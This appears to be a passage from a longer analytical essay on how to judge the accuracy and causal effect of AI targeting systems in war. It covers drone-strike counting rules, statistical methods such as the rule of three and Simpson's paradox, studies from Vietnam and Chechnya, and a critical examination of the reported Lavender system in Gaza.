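The United States reportedly used a rule of this kind for drone strikes. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* examines a New York Times report that the government in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved their innocence after their deaths. An anonymous official partly defended the practice, arguing that if men were in a house where the government knew people were building bombs, it was reasonable to assume that all of them were involved. That may often be a good inference, but it relies on the same judgement that justified the strike, so it can't be used to test that judgement.

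Israeli soldiers have described something similar in Gaza. An intelligence source says in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." The article also cites a Haaretz investigation which found that, of 200 "terrorists" the army said one division had killed, only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives. Some of the other 190 may have been fighters whom nobody could identify, so the true share of fighters lies between 5% and 100%.

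The choice of labelling rule can greatly change a total. An estimate of about 17,000 dead militants in late 2024 drew largely on officers' reports. An intelligence database limited to named militants listed about 8,900 as certainly or probably dead by May 2025. The second figure leaves out fighters the army could not name, so it is probably too low. The army told the Guardian, which took part in the investigation, that the published figures were incorrect and that it cross-checks several sources.

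Recorded precision can hide large errors if a military counts each of the dead as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise. Suppose an air force following this rule kills 1,000 people, of whom 700 were valid targets. If proof emerges for 5% of the other 300, or 15 people, recorded precision is 98.5%, while true precision is 70%. With a worse system, only 400 of the 1,000 are valid targets. If proof emerges at the same rate, for 30 of the 600 invalid cases, recorded precision is 97%. That is only 1.5 percentage points lower, although true precision has fallen by 30 points.

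Collecting more of these labels doesn't help, because every new one has the same fault. A careless but independent assessor would distort the estimate less. Suppose the assessor doesn't know why each target was attacked and misjudges one in ten of both the valid and the invalid targets. Of the 700 valid targets, 630 appear valid, as do 30 of the 300 invalid ones. The recorded precision is 66%, slightly below the true 70%. Labels make a system look more accurate than it is when they repeat its mistakes. This happened in Igloo White, where the Air Force used the same sensors to find trucks and to judge the bombing.

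Wrong labels would also affect the next version of the software if developers used them to train it. If the software mistook a farmer for a fighter and the air force recorded him as one, the next version would be trained on him as an example of a fighter.

### The rule of three

A permissive counting rule can produce a record with no errors. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that for nearly a year "there hasn't been a single collateral death" from the drone campaign. According to the Times report that ProPublica examined, the counting rule made this claim possible. CNA estimated from public data that about 8% of drone strikes in Pakistan from 2011 onwards harmed civilians, although the rate fell sharply in 2013.

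Now suppose that the labels are sound, and that inspectors check *n* strikes and find no errors. The true error rate *p* may still be above zero. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

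*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, the error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 checks that find no errors, and 1% after 300. In a campaign of 10,000 strikes, a 1% error rate means 100 wrong targets. To show that errors are rarer than one in 1,000, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks without an error. A single error among 300 checks raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

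The rule assumes that a check always reveals an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm when they report that a drug caused none. If inspectors notice only a quarter of wrong strikes, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 12/*n*. With 300 checks and no errors found, that limit is 4%.

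Independence is a more doubtful assumption in war, because targeting errors often share a cause. One outdated list of telephone numbers can produce dozens of wrong nominations in a week. Suppose the 300 checked strikes came from 30 lists, ten from each, and every list was either entirely right or entirely wrong. The inspectors have then made only 30 independent checks, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

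Real errors are usually less tightly bunched. Survey statisticians measure the bunching with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when cases in a group are unrelated and 1 when they are all alike. For groups of *m* cases, they divide the number of checks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to get the equivalent number of independent checks. With ten strikes to a list and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 300 checks are equivalent to about 107 independent ones and the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 2.8%. An inspector who has found no errors cannot estimate *ρ* from the results and has to judge from knowledge of the system which cases are likely to fail together.

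Sometimes a shared cause of error is absent from every case checked. Testers could have run thousands of checks on freshly started Patriot batteries without finding the clock error behind the Dhahran failure.

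## How could anyone tell whether the AI made the difference?

Even if inspectors checked every strike and established the exact error rate, they would not know whether the AI had raised or lowered it.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a cause on a single case as the difference between two outcomes. If *t* is the treatment, *c* the alternative and *u* the case, the effect is

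Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Let Y_t be the outcome when staff use the software and Y_c the outcome when they don't, with 1 for a wrong strike and 0 for anything else. Suppose staff using the software bomb a farmer's truck, so Y_t is 1. If they would never have noticed the truck without the software, Y_c is 0 and the software caused the error. If they would have made the same mistake unaided, Y_c is 1 and the effect is zero. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the staff dealt with the truck only once. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

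He also stresses that an effect is always measured against a particular alternative. "Without Maven" could mean a cell of 2,000 people like the one in 2003, a cell of 20 people with no software, or last year's version of the software. Maven might make fewer errors than the 20 people without software but more than the 2,000.

Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on can be fairly sure that it would otherwise have stayed dark, because little else is likely to have changed in that moment. Analysts can't bomb the same truck again without the system to see what would have happened, so they have to compare average results across many cases, some handled with the system and some without. The comparison is fair if the two groups would have had the same average results under the same treatment, and confounded if they would not.

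### What random assignment can reveal

Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the AI's advice makes the two groups alike on average. In the bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which did this, the judge disagreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of hearings when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. A test of the algorithm alone would not have shown this, because the effect depended on how the judge used the recommendation.

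The trial's design also avoids part of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose officers consider 1,000 possible targets, and a randomly chosen 500 come with the software's advice. Officers can err by hitting an invalid target or sparing a valid one, and nobody learns which spared targets were valid. But because the split is random, each group has about the same number of valid targets, *V*.

| | Valid targets hit | Invalid targets hit | Valid targets spared | Wrong decisions |
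|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 170 | 30 | V − 170 | V − 140 |
| With advice | 216 | 24 | V − 216 | V − 192 |

Subtracting one total from the other cancels *V* and gives about 52 wrong decisions prevented by the advice. The calculation needs ground truth for every target that was hit, but not for those that were spared. It also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Anyone who thinks bombing a family is worse than missing a rocket truck can give that error more weight, and *V* still cancels.

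### What changes along with the AI

Outside a trial, an armed force rarely changes only its software. It may loosen the rules on who can approve a strike, so that weaker nominations get through. A faster tempo leaves less time to check each one. Hvylya's *Twice the air power of shock and awe* also reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm assessment staff by 90%. More accurate bombs miss less often, but they don't correct a poor choice of target. Planners may turn from bridges to individual fighters, who are harder to identify. The enemy also adapts by hiding, using decoys or moving among civilians, so the same software may do worse in the sixth month of a war than in the first.

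Before-and-after comparisons mix the effect of AI with the effects of other changes. Just Security cites calculations by Professor Yagil Levy that civilians made up roughly 30 to 40% of the dead in Israel's campaigns in Gaza between 2012 and 2023, and more than 60% in the campaign that followed the attacks of October 2023. AI was prominent in the later campaign, but Israel had also changed its strike rules. The rise could have occurred whether the software made targeting worse, made no difference or kept the toll from climbing higher. The same problem arises in the war against Iran. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said that nobody knew whether the United States now tolerated more civilian harm from automated systems.

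Analysts should not remove all of these changes from the comparison, because the AI may have caused some of them. If a government relaxes its rules out of anger after an attack, it would probably have done so without the software. But if officers approve strikes faster because the software sends them more nominations, the faster tempo is part of the software's effect. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes two ways decision-support systems may affect warfare, through the scale and speed of target generation and through how people respond to the recommendations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, likewise argues that the benefits of such models depend on how people use them.

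An engineer trying to improve the software needs to know its effect with the rules and tempo held fixed, while a government deciding whether to adopt it needs to know the combined effect of the software and any changes it causes.

### When the totals mislead

The mix of targets alone can reverse a comparison between strikes made with AI and strikes made without it. In this invented example, an air force makes 1,000 of each, and inspectors later establish which were wrong.

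| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 18 wrong of 900 (2%) | 2 wrong of 200 (1%) |
| Moving targets | 20 wrong of 100 (20%) | 120 wrong of 800 (15%) |
| All targets | 38 wrong of 1,000 (3.8%) | 122 wrong of 1,000 (12.2%) |

Strikes with the AI have a higher error rate than strikes without it for both fixed and moving targets, but their overall error rate is less than a third as high. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because moving targets are much harder and make up a tenth of the strikes with the AI but four-fifths of the strikes without it.

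To separate the AI's effect from that of easier targets, an analyst can estimate how many errors the unaided staff would have made on the AI's targets. At their own error rates, they would have got 9 of the 900 fixed targets and 15 of the 100 moving ones wrong, or 24 in all (2.4%). The actual error rate was 12.2% without the AI and 3.8% with it, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. Easier targets lowered the rate by 9.8 points, from 12.2% to 2.4%, and the AI raised it by 1.4 points, from 2.4% to 3.8%.

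An officer deciding how to handle the next moving truck should compare 20% with 15% and not use the AI. The totals could still be the right figures for a different decision. Suppose the AI found so many fixed targets that the air force gave up chasing moving ones. Adopting the AI would then have caused both the easier mix of targets and the fall from 12.2% to 3.8%, although the air force would be fighting a different campaign. If headquarters had instead assigned the easy targets to the AI team, the fall would not be evidence in the AI's favour. The strike records would look the same in both cases, so an analyst would have to find out how the targets were assigned.

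Splitting the strikes by target type doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If the AI team attacked most of its moving targets at night and the other team attacked most of its by day, the AI team could have worse results on moving targets overall even if it did better both at night and by day.

### Error rates and numbers of errors

A system can also lower the error rate while increasing the number of errors. If an air force makes 100 strikes without AI and 10% are wrong, it hits 10 wrong targets. If AI lets it make 1,000 strikes and 5% are wrong, it hits 50. The number of errors rises whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

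This could explain why civilian harm remains so high if AI systems are more precise, a question raised in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The article's own explanation concerns definitions, since a strike can count as precise if it hits its intended target, regardless of who is there.

The error rate matters most to an officer judging a single nomination, while people living under the bombing have more reason to care about the total number of wrong strikes. A commander may look at how many correct strikes are made for each wrong one, and the AI does better on that measure, with 19 instead of nine.

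Whether the AI prevented errors or added them depends on what the air force would have done without it. If it would have made all 1,000 strikes anyway, at the old error rate of 10%, the AI prevented 50 errors. If it could have made only 100 strikes, the AI added 40 errors. Supporters and critics can therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about the AI's effect, because they assume different counterfactuals. Evidence on how many targets the staff could find and approve without the software would help settle the disagreement.

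### A rounding rule in Vietnam

Researchers who cannot run a trial sometimes find a situation in which something close to chance determined who was attacked. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found one in a US computer system that rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets during the Vietnam War.

American advisers collected answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A computer combined most of them into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number and merged the results into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). In a simplified version with two scores, a hamlet with 4.7 and 4.50 would get an A because both round up to 5, but one with 4.7 and 4.49 would get a B because 4.49 rounds down to 4. Planners saw only the final grade, which was one factor they considered when they assigned air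 strikes.

Two hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold were almost the same, but the one with the lower grade was more likely to be bombed. The unrounded scores no longer existed, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from the original answers and probability tables they found in an uncatalogued archive. The answers had survived on computer tapes subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM.

In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average was 28%. There was no such gap before the grades came out, or after the 1969 scores, when the system was in a pilot phase and planners did not receive the grades. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grades directly influenced the use of ground troops, naval attacks or aid teams, so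 bombing was the likely cause of any later difference between the hamlets.

Bombing made security worse. The chance that a hamlet belonged to the more secure of two groups was about 3.6 points lower just below the threshold. Dividing this by the 5.4-point difference in bombing gives a drop of about 0.67 points for each point of bombing. Going from no bombing to the average of 28% therefore lowered the chance by about 19 points, with a margin of error from roughly 5 to 32 points. Over the rest of the war, average bombing also raised the chance that a village had a squad of Viet Cong guerrillas, the communist insurgents the bombing was meant to weaken, by 27 points.

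These results apply to borderline cases. Where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it regardless of its grade, so the study cannot show what those strikes achieved. Much of the data also came from the advisers, who may have exaggerated or played down Viet Cong activity in bombed places. Dell and Querubin found similar patterns in military records and opinion surveys, which makes biased reporting a less likely explanation for the results.

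Another weakness of threshold studies is that the gap can depend on the lines an analyst fits on either side. *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis* (2020) describes a study of elections and later lifespan in which the gap vanished unless the fitted line had a steep slope right beside the threshold. Dell and Querubin's estimates held up when they changed how close to the threshold a hamlet had to be to be included. When they fitted curves instead of straight lines, the estimates stayed about the same size but became less certain, and some were no longer statistically significant.

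The study is good evidence about the effect of bombing borderline hamlets, but it does not measure whether the computer's grades helped planners choose better targets. Measuring that would require comparing planners who had the grades with planners who did not.

### Artillery fire in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base that fired at random intervals, under a doctrine meant to make movement dangerous for insurgents. The rest came from a second base, and Lyall attributes them mainly to drunken soldiers and accidents. Of the 147 places within range, 73 were shelled at least once and the other 74 were never shelled.

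If the shells fell at random, the shelled and unshelled places should have been alike, and they roughly were. Altitude was the best predictor of shelling, but given one shelled place and one unshelled place, it would have identified the shelled one only 56% of the time. Lyall still allowed that the Russians might have chosen some targets using private information. He paired each strike with a similar place that had not been shelled, matching them on ten characteristics that included recent insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps. Then he counted insurgent attacks in both places in the 90 days before and after the strike.

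| | Average attacks before | Average attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled places | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched places | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The matched places indicate how much attacks would have fallen anyway. Lyall subtracts their change from the change in the shelled places and attributes the remaining fall of 0.51 attacks, or 24%, to the shelling. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the shelling.

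Critics question whether the fire was random. Drew Conway, in Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), doubted that an army's harassing fire is ever truly random. Siroky and Dzutsati found that indiscriminate violence was more likely in forested and ethnically homogeneous areas. Lyall matched places on altitude but not on forest cover, so this objection has some merit. Matching on earlier attacks reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the Russians may have known things that were not in any public record.

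The 90-day limit is a more serious problem. *Random or Retributive?* (2016), which draws on ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages, accepts that shelling reduced local attacks in the short term. It concludes that insurgents took at least six months to respond to random violence, and that they took at least nine months to respond to violence meant as punishment and did so in other areas. Lyall had found that the first attack after a strike, if there was one, usually came within two weeks, and that neighbouring villages saw no increase. But a village that often had attacks would probably have had another one soon anyway, so the date of the first attack is a poor test for delayed revenge.

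Shelling in Chechnya appeared to suppress insurgents, while bombing in Vietnam appeared to strengthen them. Study length cannot fully explain the difference, because Dell and Querubin found worse security in Vietnam as early as the quarter after the bombing. The wars, the weapons and the measures of insurgent activity also differed. A credible comparison from one war may therefore be a poor guide to another.

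### Phased introduction and outages

Armed forces rarely give a new system to every unit at once, so the units still waiting for it could serve as a comparison group. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that researchers have used staggered introductions to study algorithms in other fields. Suppose one brigade receives an AI system in March, and its share of wrong strikes falls from 10% to 6%. Over the same months, the share in a second brigade that is still waiting for the system falls from 12% to 11%. Subtracting the second brigade's change from the first's, as Lyall did with his matched places, suggests that the system cut the share of wrong strikes by three percentage points.

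The estimate would be wrong if the first brigade was going to improve faster anyway. Commanders may give new software to their keenest unit, or send new drones and experienced officers along with the software. The waiting brigade might also strike targets that the first brigade's software had found, which would hide part of the effect. A unit that starts keeping its damage assessments in Maven might document mistakes that it used to lose track of, and so appear to get worse.

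Comparing neighbouring units at a single moment gives even weaker evidence. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between an Army region, where commanders relied on heavy firepower, and a Marine region, where commanders focused more on local security and development. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marine side, but Dell and Querubin could not rule out that other differences between the two services contributed.

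A confidence threshold could work like the rounding rule in Vietnam. If software forwards only nominations that score at least 80 out of 100, those scoring 79 and 81 should be nearly alike. Comparing their outcomes could show the effect of forwarding a borderline nomination, but not the effect of the whole system. The comparison would fail if staff lowered the threshold whenever they ran short of targets, or if they could see the scores and picked promising nominations from below the threshold.

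Outages can take the software away from a unit without warning, so an analyst could compare strikes made during an outage with those made by the same staff just before and after it. But jamming and heavy fighting can cause outages, and both also make targeting harder. Staff may postpone doubtful strikes until the system returns, which would make the unaided strikes look unusually accurate. They may also keep working from a target list that the software produced before the outage.

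Another problem is that people who have relied on software for a year may be out of practice, as Patriot crews were at tracking aircraft in 2003. Their performance during an outage would show how badly they cope with losing the system, which is useful to know, but it would probably exaggerate the system's advantage over a staff that had never used it.

Any of these comparisons would also need many strikes with verified outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, by the usual statistical standard, analysts need about 430 such strikes in each group. If investigators can verify the outcome of only one strike in ten, each group needs about 4,300 strikes in total. A few outages lasting several hours would not produce that many.

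Comparison cases also become scarcer as a system spreads. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units at once, which left no official group of units still waiting for access. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The few strikes made without Maven would be a poor comparison group, because the reason it wasn't used may also have made them easier or harder to get right.

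## What does the reported use in Gaza show?

The best-known accuracy figure for an AI targeting system comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Intelligence officers reportedly checked a sample of people whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants, and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender and this check comes from anonymous officers, whose account the Israeli military rejects.

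### The three systems and their sources

The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, revealed the Lavender software in their investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024). Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told them that the software compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

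A second system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other sites. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence about the bombing and the Gospel's part in it. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home.

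The Guardian also published the Lavender story, but its report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The Washington Post and the New York Times later conducted their own interviews. The Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, in a report republished by the NZ Herald. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in the Times, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, at least 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most of these people are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether some of them spoke to more than one outlet.

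The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify every target.

The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the commander who ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The military's claim that Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack may be a matter of wording. UPI (2024) observed that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database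 of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets.

The main claims differ a good deal in how well the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel helped to propose targets | The military's own announcements | Strong |
| New rules let officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike | Orders that the New York Times checked with officers; the military accepts that its rules changed | Strong |
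| Software scored people on how likely they were to be militants | A commander's recorded lecture, and anonymous sources in two investigations | Strong, despite the denial |
| In some units, a Lavender listing was enough to confirm a target | Anonymous sources in three investigations | Fairly strong |
| Software alerted officers when a marked person was at home | Anonymous sources in one investigation, and a similar method in another | Fairly strong for the method, weaker for the details |
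| Lavender marked 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers in one investigation | Weak |
| Lavender was right about 90% of a sample | Anonymous officers in the same investigation | Weak |
| An officer spent 20 seconds on each target | One officer's account of his own work | Good for him, weak for everyone else |

### The 90% figure

According to +972's sources, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. Because the sample included only people Lavender had selected, the 90% figure is an estimate of precision and does not measure recall, the share of all militants that Lavender found.

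If the sample contained 300 people, its sampling error is easy to work out. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way, so chance alone would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%. That is a respectable margin, and a bigger sample would shrink it further. It would do nothing about the other doubts.

One of them is what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas was Gaza's government as well as an armed group, and it employed police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers were equally loose, and 30 of the 270 people they marked as correct were rescue workers or policemen, Lavender's precision in finding fighters would be 80%. The Lieber Institute points out that facial recognition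 can confirm who someone is but not whether that person is a civilian, so even a perfect match to a known face leaves this question open. One soldier told the Post that some troops worried about this because nobody had confirmed that the men they matched were still active members.

The checkers also worked for the organisation that wanted the targets. If they relied on the same intercepts as the software, they could easily have repeated its mistakes, which is the problem of contaminated labels. They might also have scored a real fighter as a mistake because they found nothing on him. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. No outsider has been able to settle the matter, and RUSI notes that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

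The threshold also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the software then began to flag civil defence staff and police officers. In a hypothetical example, software marks 10,000 people as militants and is right about 9,000. Officers then lower the threshold and it marks another 10,000, of whom only 6,000 are militants, because people with lower scores resemble known militants less. Precision falls to 75%, but headquarters staff may still quote 90%.

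Finally, the people in the sample may not have resembled the people the air force attacked. The air force attacked marked men when tracking software placed them at home, and marked civilians may have been more likely than fighters to be at home, since some fighters slept in tunnels. Suppose that of 100 marked men, 90 are fighters and 10 are not. If the software finds 30 of the fighters and eight of the others at home, only 79% of the men it locates for attack are fighters.

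The timing is unclear too. One officer told +972 that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than the first two weeks. Another said that, a few weeks in, the lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If the first officer is right, much of the bombing happened before the check that was supposed to justify it.

Each of these doubts could easily shift the figure by ten points, about three times the sampling error.

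### Why 10% of 37,000 is not a death count

Taking 10% of 37,000 does not give a reliable estimate of how many people Lavender's mistakes killed. The 37,000 is the number of people marked at the peak, when the threshold was low, and the 10% comes from a check that may have used a higher threshold. The air force also did not attack everyone on the list. B. spoke of "thousands", and another officer described moving from one target to the next with 36,000 still waiting.

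Strikes did not always kill the men marked as targets. Three officers told +972 that the army had bombed a house when the intended target was not inside, according to the final part of the investigation, reposted by Green Social Thought. In another case, the tracking software placed a man at home at 8 p.m., but he had moved his family elsewhere by the time the army bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families were inside. Kingsley found a similar case, in which seven hours passed between the last check on a money changer and a strike that missed him but killed two women. Both strikes could have missed their targets even if Lavender had identified the men correctly.

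The multiplication also leaves out everyone who died beside the target, whether or not the software had chosen the right man. So 3,700 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on wrongful deaths.

### Twenty seconds

B. gave the figure of 20 seconds when describing his own work on junior targets. He spent the time listening to a voice on the phone to confirm that the target was male, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women members. He told +972 Magazine that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond approving the target. He said the check had shrunk to this after officers saw that Lavender was usually right, which is how automation bias tends to develop.

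According to B., most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that the voice on the line is male would not catch these errors, because the wrong man would also pass.

Other officers took longer. The Post found that vetting a nomination from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began, and one soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked with none. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. In others, according to three officers, it was enough that Lavender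 listed him. The military denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, give the fullest public defence of the later stages. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless* summarises their argument that the software's output is only "a very preliminary" step, after which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine each proposal. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, says these reviewers sometimes reject targets and send them back.

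Elliott doubts that lawyers had time to review each target properly. The military says it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at once. That gives nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds. The estimate is generous because rejected proposals also take time and the pace at the peak may have been much higher. A former military lawyer replied under the article that armies have no duty to have a lawyer review every file, and that readers should treat unnamed sources with great caution.

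A lawyer's review is also unlikely to catch Lavender's typical errors. A lawyer can assess whether a strike on a militant would be lawful, but will rarely know that the militant's phone now belongs to his brother. Senior commanders did not always know when to be suspicious either. Former officials told the Post that the intelligence reports commanders received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's.

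Human review caught some errors and missed others. One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the targeting system had attached a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic to several people's profiles as incriminating evidence. The spreadsheet was a list of at least 1,000 pupils sitting an exam. He noticed the mistake, but worried that younger officers under pressure to find targets would not. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions about what could go* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), part of the same news agency's investigation, quotes an officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although an Arabic speaker was supposed to check the translations. Estimating how often review worked would require counting the rejected nominations and checking the approved ones.

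### Missing damage assessments

Battle damage assessment would normally supply part of that second check. In earlier Gaza wars, after a strike on a commander, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether he was dead and who had died with him. In this war, +972's sources said, the army dropped the procedure for junior militants to save time. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the officers moved on, often without knowing whether the targeted man had died.

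If that is right, thousands of strikes on people whom Lavender had marked added almost nothing to what is known about its precision, and the only accuracy figure is still the one from the sample. RUSI also reports no sign that the military fed the results of strikes back into its models, so the software could keep making the same mistakes.

The same gap affected the army's estimates of how many civilians a strike would kill. These should have been easy to test by comparing each number with the outcome. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If half the sector's residents had left, they counted a house with ten registered residents as holding five people.

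On 16 November 2023 an air strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City, where 16 people had lived before the war. If 80% of the neighbourhood had left, the method would have given an estimate of about three people inside. Two surviving brothers told Kingsley that 52 people were there, because relatives had moved in for shelter, and that at least 42 died. The military said it had been aiming at a tunnel.

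One such case shows that the method could go badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often it did. Eleven officers said that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its reviews after strikes, which made it almost impossible to judge the estimates. Senior American officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the method from November 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's analyst, writing before the New York Times investigation, saw no reason to doubt the estimates, given the sophistication of Israeli intelligence. That judgment relied on reputation in the absence of measurements, as had assessments of the F-117's performance in 1991.

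### Why the death toll is not an error rate

More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of bombing, according to Gaza's health ministry. The army had changed much more than its software, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to that toll, though some critics treat it as evidence that the AI did not work.

| | Earlier wars in Gaza | After 7 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the air force bombed at home | Mainly senior commanders | Militants of any rank |
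| Civilians an officer could endanger per strike | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more | Up to 20, and over 100 for a few commanders |
| Warning shots on the roof | Standard for some kinds of target | Optional, and rare |
| Finding out who was in a building | Often by watching that building | Often by a neighbourhood estimate |

The air force also used heavier weapons. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90% of the munitions it dropped in the first two weeks, and three of +972's sources said it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones. The IDF replied that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each target.

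These choices can matter much more than the software's accuracy. For example, 1,000 strikes on houses that each killed one marked man and five civilians who lived with him would kill 5,000 civilians, even if the software had marked every man correctly.

| Share of marked men who are fighters | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Civilians as a share of the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 83% |
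| 90% | 900 | 5,100 | 85% |
| 50% | 500 | 5,500 | 92% |

Even if the software made no errors, five in six of the dead would still be civilians. If it were wrong half the time, that share would rise by only eight or nine percentage points, so nobody could estimate the software's precision from the civilian share without a very exact count of the bystanders killed in each strike.

The air force attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. In 2014 Israeli officers phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before they destroyed his house, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 they gave no warning, and a one-ton guided bomb killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby. The military had identified the right man both times, and the bomb hit the intended house.

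The later fall in deaths doesn't show how much each cause contributed either, because the rules, the bombing and the use of the software all changed at around the same time. In November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in many strikes on low-ranking militants. Its use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. By then, +972's sources said, it had also stopped using the software to generate low-ranking militants as targets in bulk.

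### Outside counts of the dead

In 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database of militants. It held 47,653 names, according to The New Arab's *Israeli figures reveal that 83% of casualties in Gaza civilians* (2025). By May 2025, it listed 8,900 of these people as dead, with 7,330 deaths classed as certain and 1,570 as probable. A source told +972 Magazine that a specific piece of intelligence supported each death recorded as certain. The reporters saw only the totals, not the names or the intelligence.

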